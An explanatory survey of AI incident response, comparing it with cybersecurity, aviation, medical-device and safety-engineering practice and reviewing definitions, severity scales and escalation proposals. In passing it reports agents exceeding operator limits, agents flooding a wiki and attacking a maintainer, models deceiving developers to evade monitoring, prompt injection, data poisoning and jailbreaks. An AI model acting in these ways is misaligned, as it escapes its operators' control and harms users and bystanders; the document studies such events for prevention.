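# Incident response for AI systems, compared with cybersecurity and safety-engineering practice

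## How cybersecurity, aviation and medicine handle incidents, and what has been written for AI

Incident response means preparing for incidents, then containing, correcting and recovering from them once someone has noticed them. The term comes from computer security, where an incident is usually an attack, such as a thief logging in with a stolen password or a gang locking a company's files and demanding money to unlock them. Airlines, medical device makers and chemical plants do related work under other names and with different ideas about why things go wrong.

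Since about 2024, governments, security groups and AI companies have been writing incident guidance for AI systems. Attackers target AI systems much as they target other software, but an AI system can also do harm when nobody has attacked it, for instance by reinforcing a distressed user's delusions. An agent, an AI system that carries out tasks using tools with limited human supervision, can also do things its operator never asked for. Responding to an incident falls partly to the developer, the organisation that builds the model, and partly to the deployer, the organisation that uses it in a product or service. Both start from methods that other fields developed.

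### A ransomware attack, from alert to repair

The current US guideline, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), gives ransomware as one example of an incident, in which an attacker makes an organisation's computers unusable and copies files from them. Suppose this happens to a mid-sized company. On Tuesday an employee types a password into a fake login page. On Saturday night the attacker uses that account to reach the file servers and starts encrypting them.

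Containment is short-term action to stop an incident from spreading, taken before anyone knows the cause. For example, suppose a monitoring tool reports a burst of changed files, and the engineer on call decides it is an attack rather than a faulty backup job. She disconnects the servers from the network and disables the account involved. She doesn't wait to find out how the attacker got in, because more files are lost every minute.

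Her colleagues then copy the disks and logs so that repairs won't destroy the evidence, and trace the intrusion to the fake login page. They find a second account the attacker created as a way back in. They close it, remove the malicious software, restore the servers from a backup made before Tuesday and watch the restored machines for some days. Meanwhile, the company's lawyers work out which authorities and customers it has to notify, since the attacker copied files as well as locking them. Later the team writes down what went wrong, and the company starts to require a second proof of identity at login.

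The company had some luck in that unplugging the servers stopped the damage, a clean backup existed, and removing the attacker removed the cause. Responders can't safely assume any of this with AI. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice because of how its developer trained it, there is no intruder to remove, and last month's version of the model may well have the same fault.

### From SP 800-3 to the six functions

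The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has published advice on incident response for 35 years. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) lists Special Publication (SP) 800-3 in 1991, SP 800-61 in 2004, and revisions 2 and 3 of SP 800-61 in 2012 and 2025. According to Nelson, SP 800-61 was originally meant to help organisations set up an incident response function for the first time.

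Revision 2 arranged incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review that feeds the next round of preparation. According to Nelson and colleagues, this made sense when incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and a team could usually finish with one in a day or two. A separate group could respond intermittently and save its lessons for the end. By 2025 incidents were frequent, and recovery often took weeks or months. An organisation that waits until recovery is complete to apply its lessons leaves itself open to the same attack in the meantime.

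NIST (2025) therefore replaced revision 2 in April of that year with a document built on its Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0. The framework, which dates from 2014 in its first version, is a general scheme for managing cybersecurity risk. It groups the results an organisation should aim for under six "functions":

- **Govern**: set the strategy, expectations and policy for cybersecurity risk, and monitor them.
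- **Identify**: understand the organisation's current risks. This function includes a category called Improvement, which collects lessons.
- **Protect**: use safeguards against those risks.
- **Detect**: find and analyse possible attacks.
- **Respond**: act on an incident.
- **Recover**: restore the assets and operations that the incident affected.

Nelson and colleagues match the old phases to the functions as follows.

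| Phase in revision 2 (2012) | Functions in revision 3 (2025) |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern; Identify (all categories); Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Detect; Identify (Improvement) |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond; Recover; Identify (Improvement) |
| Post-incident activity | Identify (Improvement) |

Every row includes improvement, which is the main change. Under the old cycle, the company in the example would have discussed the fake login page at a review after the repair, whereas under revision 3 it should warn its staff on Sunday morning. Revision 3 also counts only Detect, Respond and Recover as incident response itself, and treats Govern, Identify and Protect as broader risk management that supports it.

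Revision 3 contains much less practical instruction than a reader might expect, on the grounds that the details of handling incidents change too often, and differ too much between technologies, for a single fixed publication to cover. It provides tables of prioritized outcomes and refers readers elsewhere for procedures, including to playbooks, which set out the steps for a given scenario. AI-specific playbooks could be added under the same structure.

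A tighter constraint is that Nelson and colleagues address only cybersecurity events, though they recognise that power failures and natural disasters also do damage. Their definition of an incident, taken from US law, covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information and systems, along with violations of law or security policy. A chatbot that harms a user while running exactly as built would normally fall outside this definition. The document lists AI among other risks, such as privacy and safety, that should inform decisions during an incident.

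The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 27035. *Everyone Needs AIR* (Vidal, Moradpoor and Maglaras, 2025) lists its five phases as plan and prepare, detection and reporting, assessment and decision, response, and lessons learned. The standard differs from NIST's old cycle mainly in having a separate phase for assessment and decision, where the engineer's Saturday-night judgement about the alert would belong.

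### What each tradition assumes about the cause

Cybersecurity responders assume they face an adversary, and adversaries interfere with the response. Vidal and colleagues use the attack of 23 December 2015 on three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine as their test case. The attackers opened 30 circuit breakers and cut power to about 225,000 customers. They also flooded the call centres with calls, corrupted the firmware of remote control units and disabled backup power supplies, which made it harder for the distributors to see what was happening and fix it. Staff had to restore power by hand, which took up to six hours. Responders who expect such interference think about cutting off the attackers' access first and are careful about whom they tell.

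Aviation generally treats accidents as the result of error within an organisation. Under the international rules on accident investigation, an inquiry's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and other bodies deal with blame and liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but does not regulate or punish airlines, and Congress has barred litigants from using its reports as evidence in suits for damages. Pilots and air traffic controllers can also report their own mistakes in confidence to a system that NASA runs. These arrangements reflect the view that people who fear punishment keep quiet, and that a pilot's mistake can usually be traced to training, rosters, maintenance or cockpit design. Security specialists have wanted something similar. The Belfer Center's *Learning from Cyber Incidents* records a 2021 workshop at Harvard on an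 investigative body for cyber incidents modelled on the Board. The organisers had planned only a research agenda, but interest from Congress and the Biden administration led them to address immediate policy questions.

Incident handling for medical devices focuses on what happens after sale. A trial may involve a few hundred patients, so a fault that affects one patient in ten thousand will probably not show up until the device is in wide use. Regulators in the United States and the European Union therefore require manufacturers to monitor their devices, collect complaints, report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and correct or recall devices where necessary. The presumed cause is a defect in the device or a mismatch between the device and the way people use it. These duties apply even if nobody attacked the device or broke a rule.

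Functional safety is the engineering discipline behind emergency stops and car braking systems. Engineers do most of this work before the machine is switched on. They list the hazards, estimate how severe and how likely each one is, and add protective functions, which must be more reliable where the risk is greater. Many of these functions bring the machine into a safe state, a predefined condition in which it does no harm. For example, a factory press stops when a hand breaks the light beam in front of it. Engineers traditionally assumed that hazards arise when a component fails or a design fault makes it malfunction. Car engineers found this assumption inadequate for cameras and driver assistance, because the car can misread the road even when every part works to specification. They wrote a separate standard, ISO 21448, for such hazards, which are probably the closest match in the older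 fields to the way AI systems typically go wrong.

Each field's assumptions determine what its people look for. Suppose a hospital's AI tool begins to miss sepsis in older patients. A security team would check for tampering. An accident investigator would ask why the nurses had stopped questioning the tool, and a functional safety engineer would review the hazard analysis. The manufacturer would need to find out how many other hospitals had the same problem. An organisation that leaves AI incidents to its security team alone is likely to check for tampering and little else. This matters because most guidance on AI incidents so far has come from security.

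### The guidance written for AI

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works for the US intelligence agencies, produced one of the earliest of these documents, an incident response guidebook, in 2024. In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released a playbook from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with industry and other governments. About 150 AI specialists helped shape it in two tabletop exercises hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI. OWASP, a volunteer security community best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, issued a guide for generative AI in July 2025.

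The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group with more than 40 partners, then released an incident response framework. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks* (2025) presents it as an answer to threats that older frameworks do not handle. These include data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from, and prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text the model will read.

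NIST has also been drafting a Cyber AI Profile, which applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. In January 2026 it discussed a preliminary draft at a workshop to gather material for the next draft. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an "approach book" on incident response the same month. The most recent document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) from NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency, sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. It covers control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break limits set by its operator.

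| Issuer and document | Date | Audience | Incidents covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Q-Tel, AI incident response guidebook | 2024 | Organisations preparing for AI incidents | AI incidents |
| CISA and JCDC, AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook | January 2025 | AI providers, developers and adopters | Security incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems |
| OWASP, GenAI incident response guide | July 2025 | Security practitioners | Security incidents in generative AI applications |
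| CoSAI, AI Incident Response Framework V1.0 | Announced November 2025 | Security practitioners | Attacks such as data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection |
| NIST, Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, discussed January 2026 | Organisations managing cybersecurity risks from AI or using AI for defence | Cybersecurity risks of AI systems |
| Japan AI Safety Institute, approach book | January 2026 | Organisations preparing for AI incidents | AI incidents |
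| NIST, NSA and CISA, key practices | October 2026 | Organisations training or evaluating highly capable agents; possibly deployers | Control incidents and near misses |

None of the seven documents is law. Four deal with security, so they still assume an adversary. The October 2026 practices do not, but they cover only a narrow class of events.

Part of the push behind the US work came from the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the plan's task for NIST, which is to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to include AI in standards, response frameworks, best practices and the technical capabilities of response teams, such as the "fly-away kit" of portable equipment that a team takes to the scene. The plan calls for adding AI to "existing incident response doctrine", which more or less assumes that the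 existing doctrine will fit.

Raunak and Cihon treated that as an open question at NIST's workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026. They proposed two categories: AI cybersecurity incidents, in which someone attacks the AI system, and AI-induced incidents, in which the use, misuse or malfunction of AI causes harm without a breach of the system's own security. NIST planned a separate stream of work for each. At the same event, Nelson was cautious even about the cybersecurity category. An AI system may be the target of an attack, but it may also help an attacker deceive people or run a whole campaign. He noted that deception falls outside the working definition. He also asked which actual incidents would justify new guidance.

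NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, announces the report of a workshop in which more than 400 people took part. The future work it lists includes an update of SP 800-61, possible new resources for model developers, and a clearer division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users. The update to SP 800-61, the main US guideline, was still to come sixteen months after the Action Plan.

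### Why US documents now say "super intelligence"

The workshop's topic was called "AI incident management" in May and "SI incident management" by November. SI stands for "super intelligence". The official source of the change is the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14434 of 29 September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) from the same day describes it as an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence".

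For now, the order changes only the terminology. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), federal agencies are to use the new term, SI, in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old one. SI takes over the existing legal definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, but the President's science adviser is to propose a new definition.

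Outside government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. In the October practices, however, an "SI control incident" is a control incident with an AI agent, which need not be superhuman. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in December that some agencies were still writing "AI".

### Sharing, reporting and responding

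People in this field often use "reporting" to mean any of several activities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguished them at the May workshop in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society to help them all learn and prevent harm. Incident reporting is formal, one-way notice to an authority, usually from a company to a regulator, within a fixed period after a qualifying incident. Incident response is the work of containment, mitigation and recovery, which internal teams and affected parties carry out in real time.

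In the ransomware case, the engineer who unplugged the servers was responding to the incident, and the lawyers who notified the authorities were reporting it. If the company had warned its competitors about the fake login page, it would have been sharing information.

The Forum also warned governments against designing sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties, and against setting deadlines too short for proper analysis. These points suit the Forum's members, who would have to do the reporting, though a company may well share less if each disclosure can create a legal duty. The Forum's other warning, that a reporting mandate is no substitute for the capability to respond, is harder to attribute to self-interest.

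The published guidance does not always separate these activities. CISA's playbook mainly covers voluntary information sharing and what CISA may do with the information it receives, so a company that adopted it would still need its own response plan. The final stage of the October 2026 practices, "Report", combines notifying the government, coordinating with affected parties and sharing information with the public.

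## What counts as an AI incident and how serious it is

An organisation's incident response begins when somebody decides that an event is an incident. If the definition in the response plan doesn't cover the event, staff may just file a software ticket and leave the faulty system running. Laws also need definitions to establish which events companies must report, and databases need them to establish which events to count. The definitions written for these different purposes are quite different.

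### NIST's two categories

At NIST's May 2026 workshop, Raunak and Cihon gave working definitions for their two categories. Their definition of AI cybersecurity incidents uses the wording of CISA's playbook and covers events that endanger, or are about to endanger, an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority". It also applies to other systems that the AI enables or creates, and to the information held on any of these systems. Their examples include prompt injection, data poisoning, model theft and tampering with the software or hardware an AI system depends on.

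The phrase "without lawful authority" excludes most malfunctions. If a developer ships an update that makes its model less accurate, the update damages the system's integrity in the ordinary sense, but the developer had the right to ship it. Likewise, a chatbot that invents a court case has not gained access to anything. An agent that breaks its operator's rules is a harder case. Violations of security policy count under the US statute, but the playbook's wording leaves them out, so the agent's conduct could arguably be an incident under the statute and not under the playbook.

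For AI-induced incidents, the working definition requires that the AI system "caused harm". The examples range from a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions to a criminal who uses a model to help make a bioweapon. Raunak and Cihon add that NIST might count only certain harms, such as those to national security and public safety. An injury to a single customer or patient might then not count.

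The two definitions also treat near misses differently. An attack that puts an AI system in imminent danger is an incident even if it fails, but a malfunction counts only if it hurts someone. The difference may only reflect where the wording came from, since security law has long covered threats. Still, a team that adopted both definitions unchanged would respond to a failed attack on its model but ignore a safety check that failed without hurting anyone.

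### Does anyone have to be hurt?

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions now in use and finds that they differ mainly over whether an incident requires actual harm. The 2024 definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose wording many others have borrowed, requires it, while the draft standard ISO/IEC 25870 does not.

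| Definition | Actual harm needed? | Adversary needed? | Severity threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI incident": AI leads directly or indirectly to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Yes | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 25870 draft, "AI system incident": an event that results or can result in harm | No, near misses count | No | No |
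| EU AI Act, "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | Yes, though a breach of rights obligations is enough | No | Yes |
| California SB 53, "critical safety incident": four kinds of event involving the most powerful models | In three of the four | No, though one kind involves unauthorised access | Yes |
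| Japan AI Safety Institute, "AI incident": behaviour departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards | No | No | Yes, the risk tolerance of society or the organisation |

The ISO/IEC draft started from the OECD's reporting framework. Garris explains in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* that the OECD asked the standards committee in 2025 to turn the framework into an international standard. The OECD framework has 29 data elements, and the draft had 36 by May 2026. The drafters also chose a wider definition of an incident, with a note that it includes near misses. A wide definition has little downside here because the standard only sets out what a report should contain, not who should report, when or to whom.

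The EU and California definitions carry duties to notify an authority, which presumably explains why they are narrow. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury.
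- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm.
- Loss of control of the model leads to a death or injury.
- The model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last can apply before anyone suffers harm. A frontier model here means a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition of an incident.

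The Japanese definition, from the AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), depends on how much risk each organisation decides to accept. The book also points out, as the other definitions don't, that staff often detect an AI incident as a cybersecurity incident, and only later analysis suggests that the AI was behaving abnormally. A response plan therefore can't require staff to choose the right category before they start.

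Some databases use even broader definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection maintained by volunteers and researchers, accepts alleged harms and near harms. Another repository, AIAAIC, includes potential harm but requires that the event has become public, so an error that a hospital keeps quiet would not count as an incident.

Companies have trouble applying the EU threshold to real events. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki for programmers and left about 18,000 messages there, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). OpenAI sent the European Commission a serious incident report, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and agents' messages on a dormant wiki fall far short of serious harm to property.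 Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the separate "RubyGems" incident, and that the law is not entirely clear on how severe an incident must be.

The AI Act does not mention near misses, but Hennis found them in three measures of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. One requires a company to reassess its whole safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable. Signatories therefore have to track more than they report. Other organisations would do well to track near misses too, because an internal plan that uses the legal definition of a serious incident will start the response only after serious harm.

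### A wrong dose, under each definition

In this invented case, a manufacturer sells hospitals an assistant that recommends doses of a blood thinner. It built the assistant on a language model from another company, the developer. On Monday the developer updates the model. Nobody has attacked the system, but from then on the assistant sometimes fails to lower the dose for patients with weak kidneys. On Wednesday a patient at one hospital receives too high a dose, bleeds internally and needs an emergency transfusion to survive. By Friday nurses there have caught two more wrong doses before giving them.

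| Definition | The injured patient | The two errors the nurses caught |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, AI cybersecurity incident | No | No |
| NIST, AI-induced incident | Yes, unless NIST narrows the harms it covers | No |
| OECD | Yes | No |
| ISO/IEC 25870 draft | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Yes | No |
| California SB 53 | No | No |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Depends on the risk tolerance | Depends on the risk tolerance |
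| Aviation, ICAO Annex 13 (by analogy) | Accident | Incident, possibly a serious one |
| US medical-device rule | Reportable serious injury | Reportable malfunctions |

Under the EU definition, an event must be an incident or malfunction and lead to one of the listed harms. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* notes that the Commission's draft guidance gives misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as examples of the first part. The assistant probably met that part on Monday, and it met the second on Wednesday, when the patient bled. If she had only bruised badly, the same fault would probably not have qualified. Medical devices have their own reporting rules, so meeting the definition doesn't settle whether anyone would have to report the event under the AI Act.

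The result under California's law would be the same even if the assistant had killed a hundred people. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or badly injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also be giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Recommending the wrong dose is none of these. Someone could argue that it was "loss of control", which the statute doesn't define, but that argument would be weak because the model was answering the question it was given.

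Under the Japanese definition, the hospital can clearly tell whether the errors are incidents only if it has already decided how many dosing errors it will tolerate, and of what kind. If it decided that no wrong dose may reach a nurse, all three errors are incidents. Without a prior decision, its staff will have to debate on Wednesday whether the errors count.

Aviation grades events by how close they came to disaster. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the basis for the accident investigations described earlier, calls an event an accident if, among other things, someone dies or is seriously injured. An incident is any other event that affects or could affect safe operation, and a serious incident is one in which an accident was highly probable. If two aircraft miss each other by a few metres, that is a serious incident, and investigators examine it much as they would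 a collision.

Under this classification, the seriousness of the two caught doses depends on how the nurses caught them. If a routine second check meant to stop this kind of error caught them, both were ordinary incidents. If a nurse happened to remember the patient's kidney trouble while holding the syringe, an accident was highly probable. None of the AI definitions in the table makes this distinction.

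Under the US medical-device rule, a manufacturer must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again, in that device or a similar one the manufacturer sells. Assuming the assistant counts as a device, both caught errors qualify, because the next nurse may not notice the mistake. But the hospital has to report only deaths and serious injuries, so the manufacturer may never hear about errors that nurses corrected.

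### Attackers, accidents and misuse

The dosing case has no attacker, which once seemed typical of AI incidents. In-Q-Tel and the law firm BNH.AI analysed 169 AI incidents reported in the press between 1988 and 2021. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 95% of them involved no attacker. In-Q-Tel's definition of an AI incident accordingly covers both intentional and unintentional events, and both potential and immediate harm.

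The figure is best treated as historical, because the sample ends before ChatGPT appeared. It also probably understates attacks. Journalists can see a car crash or a biased hiring tool, but a company may not know that someone has copied its model, and has little reason to tell the press if it does. In-Q-Tel's examples of intentional failure are all attacks on the AI itself, such as data poisoning and model extraction, and none involves a person using a working AI system to hurt somebody else.

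Such misuse is prominent in more recent work. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests a set of rules for international escalation on ten cases. In four of them, people used AI against others or allegedly did so, including a state-backed espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code and the mass production of fake sexual images with xAI's Grok. One case is clearly an attack on AI systems: a network of more than 280 websites planted Russian propaganda for models to train on. In another, security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes. Two are malfunctions in a broad sense: psychological harm to chatbot users, and an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The other two are military targeting and a company's alleged failure to warn the police about a user. Gomez and colleagues picked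 the cases for variety, so the proportions don't indicate how common each type is, but the cases do show that a simple split between attacks and accidents now fits poorly.

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, suggests that misuse "maps to security in the presence of guardrails", meaning the rules and filters that stop a model from helping with certain requests. If a company hosts a model that should refuse a request and the model complies, McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, counts that as a security incident. This classification is practical because, he observes, companies already work together on security, whereas records of accidents are politically awkward because they can also matter for product liability.

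The rule works well when someone tricks a hosted chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent, because an adversary has got around a barrier, and a security team can block the account and try to close the gap. It works less well for the Grok images, which users produced at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Each image would be evidence of a security incident only if the service had a filter against such images and users got past it, so a company could reduce its count of security incidents by removing its guardrails.

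The rule also covers some events that have little to do with security. Suppose a chatbot that should never encourage self-harm encourages a desperate teenager to do it, and the teenager was not trying to trick it. Taken literally, McGregor's rule makes this a security incident, though there is no attacker to shut out and the remedy probably lies in how the developer trained the model. The rule also doesn't settle whether it is an incident when someone downloads a model, removes its guardrails and runs it at home. Perhaps for this reason, McGregor limits his claim to hosted models.

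The jailbreak is also hard to classify under *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024), which defines an AI security incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm. Following ISO, the paper defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, and a correct recipe for a nerve agent is both accurate and complete. To call the jailbreak a security incident, one has to stretch "integrity" to include the rules the developer meant the model to follow, or else treat the recipe as confidential information inside the model.

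McGregor's test is a good way to decide who should respond when somebody deliberately gets past a guardrail on a hosted model, but it is less reliable as a definition. McGregor himself closed by advising people to speak specifically of AI security, safety or misuse incidents.

### One fault, many deployments

In November 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), but there is no agreed way to count them.

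Suppose 40 hospitals use the dosing assistant, and in the week after the update 25 of them see at least one wrong dose, for 60 patients in all. The developer might count one incident, the bad update, while the hospitals would count 25 and a patient safety group might count 60. The field has not settled when an incident begins and ends, or how to count harm from one model across many deployments, and Sidhu and colleagues list this among its open problems.

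Cybersecurity partly solves this by counting flaws and incidents separately. Since 1999 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has given known software flaws their own identifiers, so reports of thousands of break-ins can cite the same flaw. Bieringer and colleagues propose the same for AI security, where one vulnerability may cause several incidents and several vulnerabilities may combine in one. With such a scheme, the 25 hospitals could attach their reports to a single record for the faulty update, though not in the first days, before anyone had found the fault. The proposal also covers only security flaws.

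How people count incidents can also affect whether anyone responds. When several hospitals each see one or two errors, most of them harmless, each may reasonably decide that nothing serious has happened. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) addresses this by requiring banks and other financial firms to add together incidents that share a root cause. Gomez and colleagues found no equivalent in the AI rules. California's thresholds refer to "a single incident", and the EU AI Act recognises that harm can spread at scale but has no procedure for grouping cases.

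Database totals need similar caution. McGregor counted 6,173 reports in the AI Incident Database in May 2026. Bieringer and colleagues, in the latest version of their paper, put the database at just over 1,500 entries in July, or about four reports per incident. The OECD's monitor, which tracks news coverage, had more than 16,600 entries. The AI Incident Database has the wider definition, since it accepts near harms, but has less than a tenth as many entries, so collection methods evidently matter at least as much as definitions.

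A rising count may also just mean that people are using AI more. McGregor proposes measuring harm against exposure, as road safety researchers do when they count crashes per mile. His example is self-driving cars, which are becoming more common but also safer per mile. For the dosing assistant, 60 errors in 600 recommendations would be a disaster, while 60 in a million might be a lower error rate than the doctors have without it. The hospitals would still want to fix the fault.

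Some harms can't be counted as separate events. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single conversation marks the start of such a problem, and waiting for it to end would mean waiting indefinitely. Gomez and colleagues suggest a method used by banks, which expect some fraud every month and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set level. An AI company would measure how often a type of harm occurs and treat an abnormal rise as the incident.

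This seems right for chatbots with hundreds of millions of users, but it has two problems. First, companies don't yet measure these harms in the same way. OpenAI's risk factors for psychosis overlap only partly with the "disempowerment potential" that Anthropic looked for in 1.5 million conversations. Second, whoever sets the baseline decides how much harm counts as normal, and at present developers would set their own.

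### How other fields turn facts into levels

Once a team has decided that something is an incident, it has to decide how serious it is, which determines who wakes up and how much they may shut down. Cybersecurity has several scoring systems. The best known, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates flaws from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the scorer rates the possible effect on confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) as 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high, and combines them:

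impact = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

A second set of numbers reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw, such as whether the attack works over the internet and whether it needs a password. A flaw that anyone can exploit remotely and that has a high effect on all three properties typically scores 9.8.

This formula doesn't measure injury to people. Its second part also can't be scored sensibly for the dosing assistant, which can give a wrong dose without anyone exploiting a weakness. Version 4.0, from 2023, lets scorers take human safety into account, but it still rates weaknesses that an attacker might use. Bieringer and colleagues mention similar severity scores for AI as a possible later step.

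CISA's National Cyber Incident Scoring System rates incidents themselves on a scale from 0 to 100. The score is a weighted average of answers to questions on topics such as the effect on operations, the information lost, the difficulty of recovery, who the attacker is and how far into the network they have got. Some of these questions suit the dosing case well, but the ones about the attacker don't apply. DORA uses measurable thresholds, including more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours and costs above €100,000. A bank can check these quickly, and a hospital can count its patients just as fast, but a threshold of 100,000 would be far too high for overdoses.

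The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) comes closer to what AI needs. It runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident, and each step represents roughly a tenfold increase in severity. Assessors rate an event on three separate questions and take the highest answer:

- How much harm did it do to people and the environment?
- How badly did it damage the barriers that hold radioactive material in?
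- How far did it weaken the layers of protection meant to prevent an accident?

The third question lets assessors rate near misses. An event that released nothing and hurt nobody can still reach level 3 if almost no protection was left. For the two doses that were caught, an assessor would note that the error had passed the model, the assistant and the prescribing doctor, leaving only a nurse to stop it.

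Early INES ratings can also be unreliable. Japanese regulators provisionally rated the Fukushima accident level 4 on 12 March 2011, the day after the earthquake. They raised it to 5 on 18 March and to 7 on 12 April, once they had better estimates of the radioactive release. The scale is meant to tell the public how serious an event is, and emergency teams don't use it to decide whether to evacuate. AI incident teams will probably want to use a single scale for both public communication and emergency decisions, which is risky if the level depends on facts that take a month to establish.

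### A proposal for international escalation

Gomez and colleagues wanted to establish when an AI incident in one country should involve others. They drew on public health, finance, nuclear safety and AI law to produce eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does an exclusion apply, for example for military use?
3. Did the AI assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? If so, escalate immediately, whether or not anyone has suffered harm.
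4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Will irreversible damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The outcome is to escalate the case, discard it or send an alert. The third criterion is modelled on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox at once. Immediate reporting makes sense when there is little time to act and nobody can see the whole chain of events. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that a developer that notices its weights have been stolen usually cannot see what the thief does with them.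 A rule that required confirmed harm would therefore apply too late.

Of the ten test cases, five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, such as the espionage campaign. The results for slower harms are harder to interpret. Gomez and colleagues report that the Grok images and the psychological harm to chatbot users reached the severity threshold once they grouped the individual cases, but that neither reached level 4 in any single category when they applied the scale's quantified descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to combine categories. The decision to escalate these two cases therefore seems to have rested on the assessors' judgement that the harm was obviously severe. They may well have been right, but another team could have reached a different result with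 the same scale, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that different assessors might disagree.

The dosing case would probably end in an alert. One serious injury is unlikely to reach level 4, but if hospitals in several countries received the same update, the near misses at one could also happen at the others.

### What nobody knows on the first evening

All of these systems need inputs that the hospital doesn't have on Wednesday evening. The doctors know that a patient is bleeding and that the dose was too high, but not whether the assistant was at fault or someone typed in the wrong kidney result. They can't rule out tampering until somebody examines the logs. They also don't know whether other hospitals have the same problem or what will happen to the patient. Brennen notes that the cause of an AI failure can take weeks to understand.

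Other organisations hold some of the missing facts. The developer knows it changed the model on Monday but can't see any patients, and the manufacturer knows which hospitals use the assistant. Until they talk to each other, each will tend to rate the incident too low.

The first criterion in the escalation proposal is a particular problem here because a case can go no further unless AI played a causal role. Gomez and colleagues allow for different levels of confidence about that role, but they discarded one of their test cases, an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. That may be the correct result in the end, but in the first hours of a real plot it would mean setting the case aside when other countries would benefit most from a warning.

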